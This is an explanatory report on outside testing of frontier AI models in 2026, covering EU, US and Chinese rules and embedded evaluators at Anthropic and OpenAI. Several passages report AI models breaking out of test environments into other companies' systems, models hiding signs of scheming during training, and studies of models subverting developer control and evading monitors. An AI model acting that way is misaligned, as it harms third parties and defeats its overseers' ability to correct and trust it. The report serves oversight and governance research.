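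The Forum's approach can fail because developers usually judge how close a model is to a threshold from their own tests. If those tests underestimate the model's abilities, the developer will think it needs less outside scrutiny than it does. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if the developer tests a model without the software tools that raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biology scores.

Commercial pressure makes this worse. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company in a hurry may push its safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early. They compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, where they say regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. A company under such pressure is also the most likely to decide that outside testing is not appropriate for a particular release.

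Voluntary testing can also put the companies that do it at a disadvantage. They pay for the tests, accept delays and publish embarrassing findings, while a competitor that skips testing does none of this. If that competitor then has a serious accident, the public may lose trust in the careful companies too. Brundage and colleagues therefore want nearly all frontier developers to take part.

That need not always mean a law. Companies already pay independent laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify ordinary products, because some buyers avoid products without a trusted certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could create similar demand by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, and that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Steady demand would probably also ease the shortage of assessors, since evaluators can hire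 more confidently when their work doesn't depend on each developer choosing to be audited.

Developers could answer part of the criticism without giving up control over the depth of testing. Before evaluating a model, a company could publish which results would lead it to call in outside testers. After the release, it could state who tested the model, for how long, and why it dropped any planned tests. The shortage of assessors does not prevent this, because a company can publish its criteria or admit that no outsider tested a model without an assessor's help.

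## The EU Code of Practice and other legal duties

The European Union has gone furthest in limiting developers' freedom to decide when outsiders test their models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks their models pose. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can do this, and its safety and security chapter sets out when outsiders should test a model, who they should be and how much time they should have.

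The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU's market or society as a whole. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Today's frontier models are well above that threshold.

### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

Before a signatory puts such a model on the EU market, it must complete a full risk assessment. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large groups or powerful people. Under Appendix 3.5, both the company's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model. The requirement for independent testing applies to each risk separately, so a company can't rely on a cybersecurity firm's tests to cover biological weapons.

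The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The company chooses a reference model that was on the market before July 2025, when the Commission published the chapter, or that has since completed the full assessment. It must know that model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. It then has to show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question
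- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk
- no known difference in design, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

Small increases could add up if each new model became the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped outside evaluation has arguably not done so, but a company could argue that it has, since the exception is part of the assessment procedure.

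The other exception is for a company that cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If it still finds nobody, it may go ahead without them, but it must count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Signatories also have to reassess a model when its abilities change materially, for instance through further training or new tools. If a signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders usually test a system only once, so this rule would change common practice if companies followed it strictly.

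### Qualifications, access and time

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and experience in testing models. They also need adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets if they receive any.

These conditions cover competence and discretion, but not how much of an evaluator's income may come from the company it is testing. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, is working on that question. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The Commission's October report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants liked the proposal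 overall but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence.

Evaluators should get "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about training data and earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineering help to fix bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. The company may not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission. UK AISI had asked for much the same protection.

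Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The appendix gives 20 business days or more as an example of what suits most risks and testing methods, so a shorter period is not automatically a breach. But a company that allows much less should be able to explain why its case is unusual.

"Appropriate" also leaves less room for interpretation here than in company policies. The Code defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. Its introduction adds that signatories will often need to adopt at least the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues match the three standards, in that order, to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a large new release would normally call for AL2, the grey-box level.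 The Commission has not endorsed their reading, and until it defines adequate access, companies and evaluators will have to negotiate it case by case.

The Code's protections for publishing findings are weaker for tests before release than for tests afterwards. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to it for monitoring, including a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. For tests before release, the Code protects evaluators' control over their findings only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A contract like OpenAI's, which requires written approval before an evaluator publishes, could therefore remain in place.

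### A voluntary code under a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, but one of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that help courts interpret it) refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate.

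A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. Other companies can show compliance by other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In principle, a company outside the Code could argue that its own staff had tested a model well enough. That argument may be getting harder to make, because the AI Office, in its October report, called outside evaluators "a key element" of assessing systemic risks and traced this to Article 55 itself.

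Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and IBM were among the original signatories of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to outside testing, according to a Commission notice quoted by the campaign website AI for Less Suffering. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the original list.

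The Code may influence companies that never signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that this chapter might shape what people expect of frontier developers around the world. That November, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, used Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 as the standard for comparing outside testing at eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

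### A stronger model with four days of outside testing

Suppose a signatory has a new model that solves 62% of a set of hacking challenges, while its previous model solved 40%. The signatory gives one cybersecurity evaluator four working days with the new model and releases it the following week. No outside evaluator tests it for the other three risks.

The company can't use the "similarly safe" exception for cyberattacks, because the new model is clearly better at hacking. It might be able to use the exception for manipulation if the new model scores no higher than the old one on manipulation tests and there is no other sign of greater danger. It would have to make the same comparison for biological weapons and loss of control, and a large general improvement would make it difficult to show that the new model is similarly safe.

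If the company could not find a qualified biology evaluator, it might invoke the other exception for that risk, but it would need evidence that it started searching early. A public call of 20 business days followed by a test of 20 business days takes eight weeks, so a company that wants to rely on this exception should start looking about that long before it plans to release the model. The exception would not apply to the cybersecurity test, because the company did find an evaluator but gave it little time.

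Four days is a fifth of the guideline. The company could defend allowing only four days if the evaluator had already prepared automated tests on an earlier, similar checkpoint and only had to rerun them. The defence would be much weaker if the evaluator had to develop new attacks or reported running out of time. A launch date chosen to beat a competitor does not affect how long a competent test takes. UK AISI had even less time with Claude Opus 4.6.

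Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model. In it, they describe the access and resources they gave evaluators, include any available evaluators' reports and explain whether the findings influenced the decision to release. If no outside evaluator took part, the company has to justify the exception it used. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has received an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith.

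The AI Office may therefore not learn about the four days until the model is on sale, and the company needs nobody's approval to release it. The public may never learn about them, because signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Breaching the Code is not in itself an offence. To fine a company, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act, for instance by failing to evaluate the model properly. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

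### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission would evaluate a model. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, up to everything the company's own employees can see. It can order the company to switch off logging so the company can't watch the tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

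Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information it has requested is not enough. It does not test every model before release. UK AISI and CAISI have no comparable right of access, since their agreements with developers are voluntary.

The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it could count against many of the most experienced evaluators, who have tested models under contract for OpenAI or Anthropic.

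On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, found the office much more cooperative before August.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. As of 6 December, it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

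The case could decide how early in a model's development the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during internal tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers them. In the Commission's favour, Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption applies, the Commission could still require tests of a finished model, but it would have little power over the earlier stage, when the models attacked Hugging Face.

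### American state laws

American states have mostly required companies to disclose what they do. The table compares the main laws with those of the EU and China.

| Law | Status | Main duty | Must an outsider test the model before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions; other companies may justify another method |
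| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, audits begin in 2028 | Publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor | No |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None for developers; the state recognises qualified evaluators | No |
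| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public | The company may do the assessment itself, but officials also test models |

California's SB 53 applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their safety frameworks must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

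The developer in the four-day example would comply with this part of SB 53 if it accurately described the evaluator's role. A developer that used no outsiders could also comply by saying so. But SB 53 requires developers to publish whether outsiders were involved for each model, which the EU Code does not guarantee. Under SB 53, Google DeepMind could continue to withhold its testers' names, but it would have to disclose that they were involved.

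New York's RAISE Act will work similarly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit. Kalkar and colleagues write that the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, and that the audits cover assessments of catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues quote narrower wording from the act, under which the auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frameworks and related duties.

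An audit of this kind and a test of a model can give opposite results. Suppose a company's framework promises that outsiders will test every new model for at least two days. If the contracts and dates show that the company kept its promise, the auditor reports full compliance and has no reason to ask whether two days was enough, or whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Another company might give evaluators two months and release a model that does well in every test, but fail its audit because it published a required document late.

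Audits can reveal problems that model tests can't, such as a company falsely claiming to have used outside evaluators or ignoring its own rules to meet a launch date. Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what those companies had published, whereas an auditor can check private records. But an annual audit will usually come after the releases it covers.

Other states are trying to increase the supply of evaluators without requiring developers to have their models tested. Under SB 813, California will officially recognise organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. A related law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has started a pilot scheme with up to five approved organisations. As an incentive to use them, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. Virginia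 has commissioned a study, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

### China's assessment before launch

China has required an assessment before public launch for longer than any of these governments. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The rule does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

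A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of other people's rights. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The company may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

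The Chinese government also tests models directly. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create "socialist" AI* that officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, were putting batches of questions to models from companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

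China therefore has compulsory testing before launch, with outsiders involved. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models, but they were looking for evaluations of catastrophic risks, and the Chinese assessment mainly concerns what a chatbot says. A model could pass it and still be good at finding software flaws. The 90% pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which would be far too many if each one helped somebody build a weapon.

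The Chinese rules make registration a condition of launch, and hundreds of services have registered, which shows that a government can impose this requirement without stopping the industry. A test with fixed questions and a pass mark helps because it is quick to run, but a company can prepare for it by training its model on similar questions.

### The federal bills and Amodei's proposal

No American federal law requires outside testing of frontier models, and the executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary framework. By early December, three major proposals were before Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would leave stronger state laws in place and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

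Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies most on private evaluators. As introduced in July, it would have organisations licensed by the Commerce Department assess very large developers every six months, Kalkar and colleagues report. This is more often than Illinois's yearly audit, but the assessments follow the calendar, so a company could release a model just after one assessment, months before the next. Transformer notes that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

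Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug regulation because a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The EU Code allows developers to release a model first and explain afterwards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

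Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed his own rules that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, including by evaluators working inside companies, and to let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would regulate use inside the company, which testing before public release does not cover. Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

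### Whether testing should be compulsory

The main reason to compel testing is that voluntary testing covers only companies willing to allow it. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few valuable developers. A law would cover companies that prefer not to invite anyone. An evaluator with a legal right to 20 days of testing would also have less reason to soften its criticism in the hope of being invited back.

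Americans also seem to broadly support legal requirements in principle. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of respondents favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if these slowed development. But few of them would have had a view on how long a test should take or who should pay for it.

Critics can reply that nobody yet knows which tests to require. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, partly because the technology changes so fast. Ziosi helped lead one of the groups that drafted the EU Code, so this concern is not limited to opponents of regulation. A test written into law in 2024 might have relied on a model's written reasoning, which was already less dependable by late 2026.

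This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring companies to give qualified outsiders access and time and to disclose the findings, because those duties can stay the same while the tests change. The EU has taken roughly this approach by putting the general duty in the AI Act and the 20-day guideline in a code that is easier to revise.

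A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of evaluators need not rule out a legal requirement for outside testing, if the law covered only major releases. Suppose ten developers each release two major models a year, and a separate team spends four weeks on each of the Code's four risks. That makes 320 team-weeks, or about seven teams working all year, which a field of a few hundred people could probably supply. The real number would be higher, because teams also need time to develop new tests, and releases tend to come in clusters.

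Sacks's charge of regulatory capture needs a more careful answer, because large companies can more easily pay for lawyers and secure test facilities and withstand a month's delay. A company that already pays for outside testing also gains if its competitors have to do the same. Legislators can limit this advantage by exempting smaller developers, as California does by applying its heavier duties only above a revenue threshold. Kalkar and colleagues worry about a different kind of capture, in which a law requires independent evaluation but lets the largest developers define the risks, decide what access evaluators get and choose what evidence counts.

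Under a draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress, the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, with at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake. The EU Code instead puts the burden of proof on the company, which may release a model only if it has determined, with a margin for error, that the risks are acceptable.

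The difference matters most when a test gives no clear answer, as happened to Apollo with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the Code, Anthropic would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable without a clear test result. Under Anthropic's own draft bill, an evaluator that could not reach a verdict would not have found an imminent catastrophe, so the government would have no grounds to intervene. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator would have to choose between approving the model without a conclusive assessment and keeping it off the market until there was one.

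## Evaluators inside the companies in 2026

Most promises and laws on outside testing apply around the time of a model's release. By 2026 that looked too late for a first outside check, because developers use their best models internally long before customers get them. These models may write code, run experiments, or help train and monitor other models. Some are never released, so tests tied to a release would miss them.

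In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested internally broke into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that in August a Meta model reportedly did the same to another company. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so developers have their own reasons to want problems found earlier.

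### What a test at release can miss

Apollo Research argued in September that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Long before launch, a misaligned model might run unauthorised operations inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor.

Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. Suppose two developers use identical models for the same work. The first monitors everything the model does and has someone on call to stop it, while the second monitors half of it and reads the alerts once a week. An outsider who tests both models shortly before release will get the same results, though the second developer is running a much greater risk.

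Training can both create problems and hide them. The rate at which o3 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20% while OpenAI was training it to be more capable, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. Signs of scheming can also increase during training and then disappear, because the model stops writing such thoughts down or learns to phrase them innocently. A tester who sees only the final checkpoint would miss this rise and fall, but one who had followed the earlier checkpoints would notice it and could ask what the company had trained the model on in between.

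Developers look for such problems themselves but miss some. Anthropic reviews its training environments, the simulated tasks used to train a model, for anything that might reward seeking power. The company says it has not measured how well the review works and that some bad environments got through.

Early tests can also miss misalignment. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called "Hacker-Opus", even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders therefore need to examine the company's tests as well as its models.

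Testing during training need not delay a launch, because evaluators can study a checkpoint while training continues. Developers can give them access to it the same way they would to a finished model. Training environments are more sensitive, but Charnock and colleagues suggest sharing small samples, because a competitor would gain little from seeing them.

Embedded assessments are meant to provide this earlier and wider view. Outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. This can be safer for the company than remote access because sensitive material stays on its own devices. But evaluators may overhear secrets unrelated to their work, and might later take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest making evaluators wait before joining a competitor, much as some American bank examiners must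 wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

METR had begun to separate its work from release dates before the July incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also answered a long questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing.

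In March 2026 METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. It reported that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside the company helped. But this was a single test of part of the monitoring by one person, and the two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

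In the second embedded assessment, at OpenAI, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They describe their access and its limits in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI first invited the evaluators for two days at the end of July. It invited them back for two days in early August to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and for two more in mid-August, when it gave them a more complete set of records. On the last visit, they learned that they had misunderstood a name that kept appearing in the agents' messages. If they had only had the first two days, they might have published the mistake.

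The three investigators at OpenAI spent six days on site, a total of 18 working days, compared with about 15 for the METR employee at Anthropic. Both assessments were small, but the OpenAI team had far more material to review. It received about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents had done and thought, or about 72 for each day of work. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

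The evaluators had seven questions to answer, all about how the models had behaved. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing another incident, and earlier incidents during training. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They could say a good deal about what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had responded well.

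METR took no payment, though OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free model use for the experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version included more than 100 extracts of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text.

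Wijk and colleagues also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident affected some of their decisions about how to draft, edit and redact the report. They stood by their main conclusions. This admission makes the report more believable, but it also confirms that evaluators who depend on a company's invitation take its reaction into account.

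### The September pledges

In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks.

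American regulators keep staff permanently at the country's largest banks, and at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. But Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do a comparable job, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them.

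The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic can send its evaluators home, which a bank cannot do with its examiner. But Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement altogether. METR had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company did not know about, and in November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast its research was accelerating. An evaluator with no power to stop anything can still give the company's board, the government and the public information they would otherwise lack.

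On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Independent evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later OpenAI announced that it would let outsiders assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company was talking to METR and Redwood Research, but it named no partners, set no terms for access, and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

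By then, Anthropic had named the consulting company Accenture as one of its embedded evaluators. Constantin reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that a common fund or governments should pay for evaluation, but that neither kind of funding existed yet. METR avoids this conflict of interest by refusing payment, but few commercial firms could afford to do the same.

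### METR's arrangement with Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's access had begun. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, and that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

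Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them. Some of the information would help criminals, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially valuable. Evaluators can see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it. SecureBio is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and the company was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

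Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that a good assessment depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Tests are especially hard to repeat when they depend on internal records that only six outsiders can read.

### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published two reports on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. They show what evaluators can learn with deep access, because testing a finished model could not answer this question.

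METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

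Anthropic's public statement was technically accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the 1.5% difference is far too small to matter when the estimate is this uncertain. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator that had seen only the public report could not have known how close the figure was to 2.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for research of this kind. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

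Five days later, in an amended S-1 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's reports may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not prove it.

METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but not most of what led to them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because detailed evidence of how AI speeds up research could also show a competitor how to do it.

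METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

These rights prevented Anthropic from quietly removing the basis for a finding and leaving the report looking complete, but they did not let anyone else check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different figure.

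Cotra, who had helped investigate the OpenAI incident, had warned about this problem in a personal capacity in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers will struggle to develop them if they have to rely on private judgements instead of seeing the evidence.

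Outside access was still worth having here, because without it the public would have had only Anthropic's statement that the factor was below two. But a short conclusion from a trusted evaluator is weaker evidence than a report other experts can examine.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with the two agreements that have the fullest published terms.

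| Assessment | People and length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Amodei pledged ongoing access | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | No company veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control in training, tests or internal use | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
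| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke them into trying, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers.

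Apollo's agreement with OpenAI treats conversations with staff differently from documents and data. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the information that is hardest to find in documents.

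Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce will use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. Transluce can read the models' raw reasoning and many records from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves participating staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

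The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is the most awkward of these terms, because the main argument for putting evaluators inside companies is that internal models may be dangerous before the public sees them. OpenAI has reduced the problem by agreeing that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. This helps if the committee acts on what it learns, but the public will not be able to tell whether it does.

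In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR will choose what to investigate within that run. It has also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitoring, as it did at Anthropic, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

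Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. It may well make models safer, but it gives the public less independent information than the other three agreements.

These terms are all better for evaluators than those in OpenAI's earlier contracts that required the company's written approval for publication. Redactions that an evaluator can disclose do less damage than a power to block the whole report. But the terms still fall short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend, which includes continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and the same access as the company's own risk assessors.

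### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Transluce has answered part of this question itself. It says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

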